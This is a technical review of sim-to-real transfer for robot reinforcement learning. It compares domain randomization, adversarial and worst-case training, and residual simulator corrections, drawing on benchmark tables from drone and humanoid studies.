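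Another possible remedy is *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), which draws simulators at random but trains the policy only on the fraction where it did worst. On a version of Hopper with varied mass, friction, damping and inertia, training on the worst tenth lowered the mean return slightly, from 3,224 to 3,063, but raised the 10th percentile, the return that 90% of the results exceeded, from 1,354 to 2,848. Rajeswaran and colleagues had to train on all the simulators for the first half of the run, because discarding the good episodes from the beginning made learning unstable. EPOpt needs no adversary network, but it still depends on the engineer's list of parameters and ranges.

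Vinitsky and colleagues present their adversaries as free of this dependence on ranges, which is true for mass and friction, but someone still has to choose the number of adversaries and their strength limit. On Hopper, held-out returns rose with up to three adversaries, then generally declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that adversaries in larger populations trained too little because the total amount of simulation was fixed.

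### How fair the comparison was

The validation tests favoured the randomized policies, which had trained on exactly the same ranges. The held-out tests were fairer, but they still varied friction between the same limits, so the randomized policies had already trained with that kind of error. The adversaries could not change mass or friction. However, Vinitsky and colleagues used the validation tests to choose the learning rate and other settings for every method, so the adversarial policies also benefited indirectly from those ranges.

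The adversaries were also more limited than Pinto and colleagues' version. Altered motor commands can make a joint move as if it were heavier or stiffer, but they can't push the torso sideways from outside. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that this is why a single adversary helped less in their experiments than in the original ones, where engineers had chosen where the forces acted. Training against a stronger kind of adversary might have given better results on the friction tests.

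Lee and Lee (2026) show in *Taming the Adversary* how much the choice of test can matter. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum on a simulated cart, with 20 runs per method. The table gives the mean cost, where lower is better.

| Training | Worst combination of masses | Strongest steady push |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19.4 | 28.8 |
| Randomized masses | 11.8 | 53.6 |
| RARL | 21.9 | 28.5 |

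Randomizing the masses helped when the masses changed but nearly doubled the cost when something pushed the pendulum. In the push test, RARL beat randomization but did no better than plain training. The ranking might have been different if Vinitsky and colleagues had tested their robots with steady pushes instead of changed friction.

None of the policies had memory; each received only the latest observation and its previous action. The friction and the adversary stayed the same throughout an episode, so a recurrent policy could have adapted to either. Memory might have improved both methods, and the experiment can't show which would have improved more.

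Vinitsky and colleagues used no real robot either. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two approaches on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The randomization and the adversary could disturb the same quantities, including sensor readings, motor commands and joint torques, within the same limits. Training penalized the adversary for every step on which it interfered, so it learned to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the approach to a staircase. Each policy made 20 attempts on each of five kinds of terrain.

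| Terrain | Randomized | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, the adversary-trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts and the randomized one in 64, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Both methods could use the same disturbances, so the result supports choosing disturbances deliberately rather than at random. But the adversarial training started from a policy that could already walk, so additional training may explain part of the gain. The timing of the attacks also mattered. In simulation, policies trained against a strong adversary that interfered at every step became so cautious that they did worse than the randomized policy when there were no disturbances.

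## Benchmarks of average-case and worst-case training

The adversaries in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments could disturb only the motor commands, while the tests changed mass and friction. In a more direct form of worst-case training, the adversary chooses the masses and frictions itself. It can choose them from the same range that randomization samples, which makes the two objectives easier to compare.

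### Training against the worst parameters

Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, proposed a method of this kind called M2TD3. It extends TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, by giving the critic the simulator parameters ξ, as Peng and colleagues did in their puck experiment. The critic can therefore estimate how well the current policy would do at any friction or mass in the range. The program keeps five guesses at the worst ξ and repeats these steps:

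1. Draw ξ at random around one of the guesses, run the policy in that simulator and train the critic on the results.
2. Use the critic to find the guess with the lowest predicted return.
3. Change the policy slightly to raise the return at that guess, and change the guess slightly to lower it.
4. Replace a guess with a random one if it is too close to another, or if it is the worst of the five less than 5% of the time.

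Step 3 changes both sides at once, whereas RARL, Pinto and colleagues' method of training with an adversary, trains them in turn. Tanabe and colleagues give an example in which taking turns fails. With one coefficient set to 4, the policy chooses x to maximize, and the adversary chooses y to minimize,

f(x, y) = y² − x² + 4xy

The policy's best reply to any y is x = 2y, and the adversary's best reply to any x is y = −2x. Starting from y = 1, alternating best replies give x = 2, y = −4, x = −8 and y = 16, and the values keep growing without limit. If both sides instead take small gradient steps, they spiral in to x = y = 0, where neither can gain by moving. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from that point shrinks by about 11% per step. Small steps are not guaranteed to converge with neural networks, but the example shows that RARL can fail because of how it trains, even when the worst-case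 problem has a simple solution.

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six simulated robots, each with one to three uncertain masses or friction coefficients. They tested each policy on every combination of ten values per parameter, with 30 runs per combination, and reported the lowest mean return as the worst case. The table shows the version of each task with the most parameters, plus two with a narrower friction range. RARL's adversary also chose parameters here, instead of applying forces. Each figure is a mean over ten trained policies.

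| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, randomized | Worst case, RARL | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomized | Average, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100 | −320 | −2,380 | 2,660 | 3,620 | −1,310 |
| Half Cheetah | 930 | 1,090 | −810 | 3,790 | 5,540 | −210 |
| Hopper | 284 | 210 | 164 | 850 | 1,500 | 470 |
| Humanoid getting up | 62,000 | 54,100 | 55,400 | 109,000 | 104,000 | 87,000 |
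| Pendulum on a cart | 356 | 57 | 2 | 613 | 918 | 307 |
| Walker2d | 1,940 | 1,320 | 0 | 4,270 | 4,480 | 210 |
| Half Cheetah, narrower friction | 5,270 | 6,760 | −520 | 6,000 | 8,110 | −420 |
| Hopper, narrower friction | 2,880 | 3,420 | 510 | 2,960 | 3,440 | 560 |

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13 of the 19 tasks, and randomization had the higher average return on 13. Each method usually did better on the measure it was trained for. The contrast is clearest on a version of the pendulum task where only the pole's mass varied. The average returns were close, at 966 for M2TD3 and 932 for randomization, but the worst-case return was 822 for M2TD3 and only 318 for randomization, because the randomized policies did badly with light poles.

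The last two rows show when worst-case training isn't worthwhile. On the Hopper task where only friction varied, lowering the upper limit from 3.0 to 2.0 raised the worst-case return from 528 to 3,420 for randomization and from 621 to 2,880 for M2TD3. Within the narrower range, a policy's worst return was nearly as high as its average, so improving the average also improved the worst case. M2TD3, which solves a harder optimization problem, produced a worse policy, as Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge.

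An adversary can also have too much freedom. In M3DDPG, an older method, the parameters can switch to their most damaging values at every step, although a real robot's mass doesn't change from one moment to the next. M3DDPG uses DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 improved on, so the fair comparison is with a version of M2TD3 that also uses DDPG. That version had a higher worst-case return than M3DDPG on 17 of the 19 tasks.

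RARL's low scores should be read with similar care, because it also used DDPG, while randomization used TD3. The DDPG version of M2TD3 beat RARL in the worst case on all 19 tasks, so DDPG can't be the only reason for RARL's low scores. But that version lost to randomization on 12 of the 19 tasks. Changing the underlying learner was enough to reverse the ranking of worst-case and average-case training.

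### The same learner for every method

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) removed this difference in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning. They trained every method with TD3 for five million steps, using the same network design and ten random seeds. They used five of the same robots, with three uncertain parameters each. In the table, 0 is the score of plain TD3 trained in the normal simulator, and 1 is the score of M2TD3.

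| Robot | Worst case, randomized | Worst case, RARL | Average, randomized | Average, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| Half Cheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| Humanoid getting up | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker2d | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.68 | −0.30 |

In the worst case, randomization beat RARL on Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and RARL beat randomization on Ant and the humanoid. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the paper's normalized and raw scores both support the ranking given here. The differences on Ant, Half Cheetah and Walker2d are too large to be plausibly due to chance. On Ant, RARL had a raw score of 960, against 20 for randomization. The humanoid's scores varied so much between runs that its ranking means little.

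M2TD3 had the highest worst-case score on every robot except Half Cheetah, but its lead over randomization is clear only on Ant, where it scored 2,323. Randomization had the highest average return on all five robots, beating M2TD3 by 54% on Half Cheetah and barely 1% on the humanoid.

RARL had better worst-case performance than plain training on every robot, but worse average performance on three of them. Zouitine and colleagues take this as an example of how robust training can produce policies of little practical use. However, the tests may have put RARL at a disadvantage, because they varied masses and friction, which the randomized policies had trained on directly, whereas Zouitine and colleagues describe RARL's adversary as applying forces.

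The ranges were also extreme. Half Cheetah's friction went up to ten times its normal value, and Hopper's torso mass ranged from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the normal 3.53. Many of the worst-case scores therefore come from simulated robots that are unlikely to be built. If an engineer had measured the robot and could use a narrow range, the problem would be closer to the narrow-friction tasks, where randomization scored better on both measures.

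Randomization at first failed on Half Cheetah for Vinitsky and colleagues, but in *RRLS* the randomized policies averaged 6,170 on it, compared with 2,351 for plain training. This time the training range included normal friction. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that randomization does well on Half Cheetah because the robot is naturally well balanced, so it doesn't need a cautious policy.

### Sensor errors, delays and other disturbances

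Real robots can differ from simulation in more than masses and friction. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested policies under 273 settings that also included sensor noise, disturbed commands and delays. (This is not the Chen and Hu team that proved the bounds on policies with memory.) The main comparison covered 14 robust methods and 6 standard algorithms, with 220 settings sorted into four levels of severity. On a scale where a random policy typically scores 0 and a strong one 100, the robust methods led the standard algorithms by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew, so the smaller gap in points doesn't necessarily mean a smaller proportional advantage.

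These averages are weak evidence about randomization in particular, because eight of the 14 robust methods learned from fixed recordings without interacting with a simulator. Part of the lead also came from the base algorithms that the robust methods built on. One group of methods led the standard algorithms by 9.8 points on average but improved on its own base algorithm by only 2.5.

In these tests, Chen and colleagues ran randomization on SAC but RARL on PPO and TRPO, so differences between the two methods may partly reflect the base algorithms. SAC reuses old experience, while PPO and TRPO learn only from recent trials. An appendix compares methods with their own base algorithms, but it groups randomization and RARL together and reports only their joint gain of 6.6 points. *RRLS* is therefore the cleaner test of the two.

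The main tests were also difficult for policies trained with randomization. On the three locomotion robots, training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, but the tests varied them by up to 40%, so three of the four severity levels were outside the training range.

A separate test on Hopper compared the methods under different kinds of disturbance. Randomization with SAC did best when the physics changed or commands arrived late, though its training hadn't included delays. A policy trained with PPO against an adversary that falsified its sensor readings did best under sensor errors and disturbed commands, even though the adversary had never altered the commands. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended purpose doesn't reliably predict where it will be strongest.

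Differences in memory and training length may also explain some of the ranking. The policy trained against the sensor adversary had an LSTM memory covering 100 steps and trained for about five million steps, compared with one million for the randomized policy. The test covered only one simulated robot, and the command delays were short, at most 8 ms.

With slightly longer delays, where commands arrived one or two steps late (8 to 16 ms), Hopper lost about two thirds of its score, because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall instead of just slowing it down. Chen and colleagues then combined delays with changed physics, noisy commands and pushes. The strongest method that learned in a simulator and the strongest that learned from recordings both dropped to less than half of their undisturbed scores. Neither method was randomization, so this test doesn't measure how well randomization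 copes with combined errors.

### High returns that hide failures

The worst-case return still reflects only what the reward measures. A robot can strain its joints while finishing its task, and the strain won't affect any return unless the reward penalizes it.

Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) measured such failures separately in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, using five simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each step that broke a safety rule added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 100 per run of 1,000 steps. Every method used the same safe learning algorithm, which raises the reward while trying to keep the expected cost within the limit. They then tested the policies in simulators with altered physics. The table shows reward and cost relative to safe learning alone.

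| Training | Tests within the cost limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe learning alone | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| With the wrong parameter randomized | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| With an adversary acting 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| With an adversary acting 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| With altered transitions | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

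Randomization earned the highest reward but exceeded the cost limit in about a quarter of the tests, even though its training included half of the test simulators. Queeney and colleagues think this is probably because it optimizes the average. Suppose a policy has a cost of 40 in nine simulators and 400 in a tenth. Its average cost of 76 is within the limit, but its cost in the tenth simulator is four times the limit.

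The third row shows that the benefit of randomization depends heavily on which parameters are varied. When training varied a different parameter from the one that changed in the test, the policies were hardly safer than those trained without randomization.

The adversaries occasionally took over the robot's actions and tried to raise the cost. Acting more often made the final policies safer but reduced their reward. The method in the last row, which Queeney and colleagues proposed, avoids running an adversary on the robot. It records ordinary transitions from one state to the next and then alters them before training the critics:

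altered next state = s + (s′ − s)(1 + δ)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the recorded next state, and a network chooses δ, which averages about 2% in size, to make the outcome as bad as possible. If a joint turned by 0.100 radians, for example, the critics might train as if it had turned by 0.098 or 0.102. This method requires no list of simulator parameters, and its policies earned more reward than those trained with the more active adversary while being nearly as safe.

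In a more extreme case from *RobustRLlib*, a simulated Franka arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 cm while keeping a separate joint-limit cost below 20 per episode. The tests moved one quantity at a time outside the training range, for example by making the handle more slippery or delaying commands by 50 to 67 ms. Chen and colleagues compared SPiDR, a method for safe transfer, with PPO plus randomization. Both succeeded in about 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in 84% and PPO plus randomization in none.

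The result is not evidence against randomizing the physics, since SPiDR does that too. The difference is that SPiDR trains with a cost limit and makes the cost pessimistic. It compares the next states predicted under several random draws of the physics and adds a penalty:

penalized cost = cost + 0.075 × variance of the predicted next states

The penalty is large in situations where the simulators predict different outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid them. The plain randomized policy was trained without a cost limit, so nothing in its training objective discouraged strain on the joints, and it met the limit 0% of the time. Queeney and colleagues' randomized policies were trained with a limit, which explains why they met it much more often.

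High returns were also misleading on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. When commands arrived 20 to 80 ms late, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

### Between the average and the worst case

Some methods train for an objective between the average case and the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues tried a softer version of M2TD3, which trains on all five guesses at the worst case at once and gives more weight to those that have most often been the worst. Its worst-case return was higher than the original's on 9 of the 19 tasks and lower on the other 10.

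Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, set the position on the scale explicitly. Their method, RAPO, starts with a group of K simulators with different physics and a prior weight ρₖ for each. It then finds new weights wₖ that

minimize Σ wₖ · J(π, ξₖ) subject to KL(w ‖ ρ) ≤ κ

The weights shift towards simulators where the current policy does badly, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence limits how far they can move from the prior. The solution has the form

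wₖ ∝ ρₖ · e^(−β·J(π, ξₖ))

where β is as large as the limit κ allows.

Suppose three simulators have equal prior weights, and the policy's returns in them are 100, 80 and 20. With κ = 0, each simulator keeps a weight of one third, which gives the average-case objective. With κ = 0.24, the weights become 13%, 20% and 67%. At κ = ln 3 (about 1.10), all the weight can go to the hardest simulator, which gives the worst-case objective for this group.

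RAPO still runs the policy in the normal simulator. It uses the weights when training the critic, drawing more of the possible next states from the harder simulators. EPOpt, by comparison, discards every episode outside the worst fraction. Limiting the weights should also reduce the damage from simulators in which the task is impossible, a problem for Active Domain Randomization. In the example above, the hardest simulator could receive at most about two thirds of the weight at κ = 0.24.

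A second part of RAPO makes the critic pessimistic about individual steps. The usual training target includes the average value V of the possible next states. RAPO replaces this average with

−(1/η) · ln E[e^(−ηV)] − ε/η

where ε limits how far the probabilities may shift towards bad outcomes, and an adversarial network estimates the best η for each state. If two next states are equally likely and have values of 10 and 0, the ordinary average is 5. With ε = 0.33, the formula can raise the probability of the bad outcome to 88%, which lowers the value to about 1.2. Simply taking the minimum would give 0, but that assumes the bad outcome is certain, a larger shift than ε permits.

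Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO outperformed earlier robust methods and generalized better to physics outside the training distribution. Engineers still have to choose the group of simulators and both limits, so they also decide how much average performance to give up for better performance in the hardest cases.

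## When the real robot falls outside the training range

As Kovalev and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the real robot lies within the training range. If it carries a heavier load than any in simulation, engineers can widen the range or measure the load. If the mismatch is structural, meaning that the simulator's equations don't capture how the robot behaves, better parameter values alone won't close the gap between simulation and reality.

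### A push outside the range

In the push example, training covered only ξ = 0 and ξ = 1. Suppose the real value is 3.

| Policy | Push | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 0.1 | 8.41 |
| Worst-case | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| With memory, able to infer only 0 or 1 | 1 | 4 |

The third row assumes that the policy, after observing the result of one push, chooses 1, the nearest value from training. Training doesn't ensure this. In simulation, the first push of 0.1 either went 0.1 too far, so the next push should be 0, or fell 0.9 short, so the next push should be 1. On the real robot, it falls 2.9 short. A network that learned to add the shortfall to its last push will push 3, with no error. One that learned to push 1 after any large shortfall will have a squared error of 4. Another might react erratically to the unfamiliar input and push −2, for a squared error of 25. All of these networks make the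 same pushes in training, so no test inside the training range can distinguish them.

### Heavier loads and a different drone

Results on real robots vary in the same way. The table lists results from *CPG-RL* (2022), *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *HLO-AMP* (2026), in that order. The A1 and Go2 are four-legged robots.

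| Robot and task | Load in training | Load in test | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, trotting | Up to 5 kg | 13.75 kg | No noticeable drop |
| Go2, carrying loose boxes | Two boxes | Three boxes | 33 of 40 trials, against 35 with two boxes |
| Humanoid, moving a box | Up to about 7–8 kg | 7 kg | 2 of 3 trials |

A policy can keep working far outside its training range. The A1 carried more than its own weight, which *CPG-RL* attributes partly to the robot's stiff joint control.

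The humanoid had trouble even within its training range. It needed several attempts to lift the 7 kg boxes, and it usually failed by losing its grip. Its motors were also close to their limits, and sustained work at that level made them overheat and shut down. Training with heavier simulated boxes can't make the real motors stronger.

Failure can also be abrupt. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies to race two drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch. They measured each drone's parameters and trained policies with those values fixed or varied by up to 10, 20 or 30%. Each policy crashed in at least 99.8% of runs when tested in a simulation of the other drone, even with the widest training ranges. The two drones' thrust ranges nearly met, with the small drone's ending at 18.6 and the large drone's starting at 19.0. A general policy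 trained on ranges that covered both drones crashed in 5.4% of runs with the small drone and 1.2% with the large one.

They also tested each policy on the real small drone in three 12-second flights. The table gives mean rewards and the mean number of gates passed.

| Training range | Simulated reward | Real reward | Real gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured values only | 80.9 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Within 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 38.7 |
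| Within 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 35.3 |
| Within 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 37.0 |
| Both drones | 69.8 | 49.3 | 31.0 |

The unrandomized policy did best in simulation but soon missed a gate in every real flight. The measurements can't have been exact, and the simulator ignored some effects, such as gyroscopic forces. Randomizing over a 10% range was enough to make up for these errors. Wider ranges narrowed the gap between simulated and real rewards, but mostly by lowering the simulated reward.

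### Backlash, contact and a softer gripper

Structural mismatch can be hard to recognize because its effects may look like those of a wrong parameter. For example, gears can have backlash, or play between their teeth, so whenever a motor reverses, it has to turn through the gap before the joint moves. With a 2° gap, the joint responds 100 ms late if the motor turns at 20° per second, but only 10 ms late at 200° per second.

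An engineer who measured this joint at one speed might conclude that it has a fixed delay. Randomizing the delay from 10 to 100 ms would include both values, but if the program draws the delay once per episode, it stays constant no matter how the policy moves. Moving more slowly is a sensible response to a long delay in those simulators, but it makes the delay longer on the real joint.

A delay that changes during a run causes a similar problem, but engineers can redraw the delay within each episode. Errors in simulated contact are harder to correct. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save computing time by treating contacts as single points or as springs and dampers, whereas real materials deform and alternate between sticking and slipping. A policy trained this way may let objects slip unexpectedly. Wear adds errors that grow after deployment, and repairs can do the same,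 as they probably did for OpenAI's hand policy.

Another option is to change the robot itself. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) trained a policy in a randomized simulator to pick up objects with a rigid gripper. Hughes then tested the same policy on the real robot with a rigid gripper and with a compliant one, which gives way when pressed. In both cases, the table was 6 mm higher than normal.

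| Gripper | Lifted the object | Safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

A gripper that aims 6 mm too low presses on the table with a force equal to its stiffness times 6 mm. At an illustrative stiffness of 10 N/mm, the force is 60 N, enough to trigger many safety systems, but at 1 N/mm it is only 6 N.

All four percentages match whole numbers of trials out of 30, which suggests about 30 trials per gripper. With that sample size, the fall in safety stops is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain in lifts is less certain. The policy had trained only with rigid parts, so the compliant gripper made the real robot less like the simulated one. The performance gap shrank even though this reality gap grew. The robot still failed to lift the object in more than a third of trials.

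### Swift: correcting a drone simulator

Engineers can also measure what the simulator gets wrong and add a residual model, a correction learned from real data. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Swift, a drone that raced against human champions using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Their procedure was as follows:

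1. Train a policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. Fly it around the real track three times, about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system records the drone's exact movements.
3. Fit one model to the errors in the simulated accelerations and another to the errors in the drone's own estimates of its position, velocity and orientation.
4. Add both models to the simulator and train the policy for another 20 million steps.

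The acceleration errors were largely repeatable, so Kaufmann and colleagues used a lookup method that finds the five recorded moments most similar to the simulated one and averages their errors. The estimation errors varied from flight to flight even in similar situations, so the team fitted Gaussian processes, the kind of statistical model that BayRn uses to predict returns, and drew a new pattern of drift from them during training. This second model is a form of randomization fitted to data, but the team did not randomize the drone's physics.

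The human pilots had a week to practise on the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race time beat the best human time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from flying more slowly. Swift had some advantages unrelated to training. It reacted in about 40 ms, compared with 220 ms for expert pilots, and it could measure accelerations that the pilots couldn't feel from the ground. The pilots' cameras, however, refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

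Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's method with randomization, but only in simulation. A policy trained with randomized physics and observations completed the track under ideal conditions but couldn't finish a lap when the test included realistic aerodynamics or estimation errors. Swift's method succeeded in every condition. However, it had also learned from real flights, which Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge made the comparison unfair. When they gave the other methods the same model of the estimation errors, those methods completed more of the track, but only Swift's completed it reliably. A better-chosen randomization range might also have improved the randomized policy's results.

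Swift's simulator and control setup help explain why it succeeded without randomized physics when Ferede and colleagues' unrandomized policy failed. The simulator included a detailed aerodynamic model and corrections based on data from the track itself. Swift's policy also set the total thrust and rates of rotation, which a conventional flight controller turned into motor commands. Ferede and colleagues' policy commanded the motors directly, so no other controller could compensate for errors in the motor model.

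Swift's corrections apply to one drone on one track. The lookup method always averages five recorded moments, even when none resembles the current one, so on a track with sharper turns it would apply errors recorded in gentler ones. A second round of real flights and fitting changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift had not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies. They also note that its vision depended on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

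### ASAP: correcting a humanoid's actions

A humanoid has many more joints than a drone has propellers, and its feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, corrected the simulator by changing the commands it receives. They first trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy athletic movements from videos of people, with ordinary domain randomization. They then recorded the real robot performing some of these movements and trained a second network, Δ, so that

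f(s, a + Δ(s, a)) ≈ real next state

Here f is the simulator, s is the recorded state and a is the command the real robot received. The training program starts the simulator from a recorded state, applies the corrected command and rewards Δ for bringing the simulator close to the next recorded state. It also penalizes large corrections. Afterwards, Δ stays fixed in the simulator while the original policy trains further.

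The finished policy runs on the robot without Δ. Suppose a real motor delivers only 80% of the commanded force. Δ then subtracts 20% from each command in the simulator, so the policy learns to command 1.25 when it needs a force of 1. On the robot, the motor's own weakness reduces 1.25 to 1. If the engineers also applied Δ there, the command would be reduced twice and the force would be only 0.8.

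Collecting the data was the hard part. In simulation, Gao and colleagues found that correcting all 23 joints took more than 400 recorded clips. On the real robot, the fast movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage makes the simulator especially inaccurate, and 100 clips were enough. The team also needed a motion-capture system.

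The table gives the average position error of the robot's body on two real movements. The recordings used to train Δ included the kick but not the "Silencer", a basketball celebration that involves balancing on one leg.

| Movement | Randomization only | With ASAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm | 18% |
| "Silencer" | 159 mm | 112 mm | 30% |

The correction evidently carried over to a new movement, although one example can't show how far this extends. The ASAP policies had also trained longer than those they were compared with, but a test between two simulators suggests that extra training doesn't explain the whole improvement. Further training with random noise on the actions lowered the error to 150 mm at best, while ASAP reached 126 mm. The random noise was applied in the same way to every joint, whereas the learned corrections were largest at the ankles and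 knees and differed between left and right.

Gao and colleagues also tried a residual model that corrected the simulator's predicted next state directly. When they replayed one-second recordings, its posture error was 21.5 mm, compared with 22.9 mm for ASAP. But policies trained further with it completed only 67% of the hardest movements in one test simulator, compared with 100% for ASAP. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, with small errors building up over time. A network that can change the state directly can also move the simulated robot in ways that no motor command could, and the policy may learn to rely on those movements.

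ASAP applies its corrections through the simulated motors, which keeps the motion physically plausible but limits the effects the corrections can represent. Correcting the ankle commands can't fully reproduce a weak knee or someone pushing the robot's shoulder. If such an effect appears in the recordings, Δ may reproduce part of it through the ankle commands, and the policy will then learn to compensate in the wrong place.

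### FADA: two minutes on the real robot

Swift and ASAP both return to the simulator after collecting real data, whereas *FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts part of the policy directly. It divides the policy into two networks. A planner predicts what the robot's sensors should read over the next six time steps (0.12 seconds), and an inverse dynamics model then chooses the action that should produce those readings.

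If the robot picks up a heavy basket, the intended movement may stay much the same while the forces needed to produce it change. FADA therefore keeps the planner fixed and adapts only the inverse dynamics model. The robot attempts the task for about two minutes and records its actions and the sensor readings that result. Even a clumsy step correctly shows what an action does, so the method needs no rewards, expert demonstrations or motion capture. To avoid overfitting, FADA freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Xie and colleagues retrained the whole model instead, errors rose by 10 to 29% in their simulated tests.

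They counted successes on two tasks with real humanoids, running five trials per method. A Unitree G1 had to walk out and back along a narrow ramp, and a Booster T1 had to drag a 6 kg laundry basket across a line.

| Policy | Ramp | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy with memory | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FADA before adaptation | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| FADA after adaptation | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All three policies had trained with domain randomization, so the increase from 2 to 9 successes in ten trials measures the benefit of adding two minutes of real data. On three other real tasks, adaptation reduced the error by an average of 27%. One was a kung fu routine on soft mats, and the training simulator didn't model the mats' deformation, so FADA can help with some structural mismatch as well as with unfamiliar loads.

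Xie and colleagues then measured how far the correction extends by attaching heavier loads to a T1 in a second simulator. Training had varied the load from −3 kg, which makes the robot lighter, to 6 kg. The table gives the relative error in walking speed, where lower is better, and the share of each run completed before a fall.

| Load | Adapted at this load: error | Completed | Adapted at 10 kg: error | Completed |
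|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.85 | 100% | 0.88 | 100% |
| 5 kg | 0.87 | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |
| 10 kg | 0.93 | 100% | 0.93 | 100% |
| 15 kg | 0.99 | 100% | 1.09 | 98% |
| 20 kg | 1.28 | 94% | 1.60 | 80% |

At 20 kg, the policy without adaptation had an error of 2.44 and completed 43% of each run. A correction learned at 10 kg removed much of that error, though less than one learned at 20 kg. The decline was gradual in this test, but only one quantity was changed.

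The method failed at 30 kg because the robot fell before it could record enough useful motion. The policy has to work at least partly before FADA can improve it, so domain randomization still matters for getting the robot through its first two minutes. Xie and colleagues also note that the inverse dynamics model may be specific to its task. A correction learned while the robot walks with a load might not help it drag a basket.

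### Recognizing unfamiliar dynamics and stopping

When no correction is available, the safest response may be to stop. This requires the policy to notice that its training no longer applies. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study this problem for policies that imitate an expert, which could be a person or another controller. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, along with recordings of the states alone in the test environment. The basic version works as follows:

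1. From a given set of candidate policies, keep those that match every expert action in the training recordings, and choose one of them to run.
2. Use the test recordings to select a small committee from the rest.
3. Run the chosen policy, and stop as soon as any committee member would act differently.

In the push example, a network that adds the shortfall to its last push and one that always pushes 1 after a large shortfall produce the same pushes throughout training. When the push falls 2.9 short, the first would push 3 and the second 1. This disagreement shows that the training data don't determine the right push.

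The algorithm chooses the committee so that, for any remaining candidate, it almost always stops the run by the time that candidate would disagree with the chosen policy. If the expert's policy is among the candidates, as the theory assumes, the committee will almost always stop the run before the chosen policy does anything the expert wouldn't.

Goel and colleagues turn this argument into a guarantee. Suppose there are n recordings from each environment and |Π| candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following two quantities are both at most 6·√(6k·ln|Π| / n), where k is log₂(5/δ) rounded up:

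- how often the policy stops in the training environment
- its extra cost over the expert before it stops in the test environment, as a fraction of the largest possible cost

The guarantee holds no matter how much the dynamics have changed. But like the bounds on policies with memory, it gives impractical numbers. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, k is 7, and keeping both quantities below 10% takes about 2.1 million recordings from each environment.

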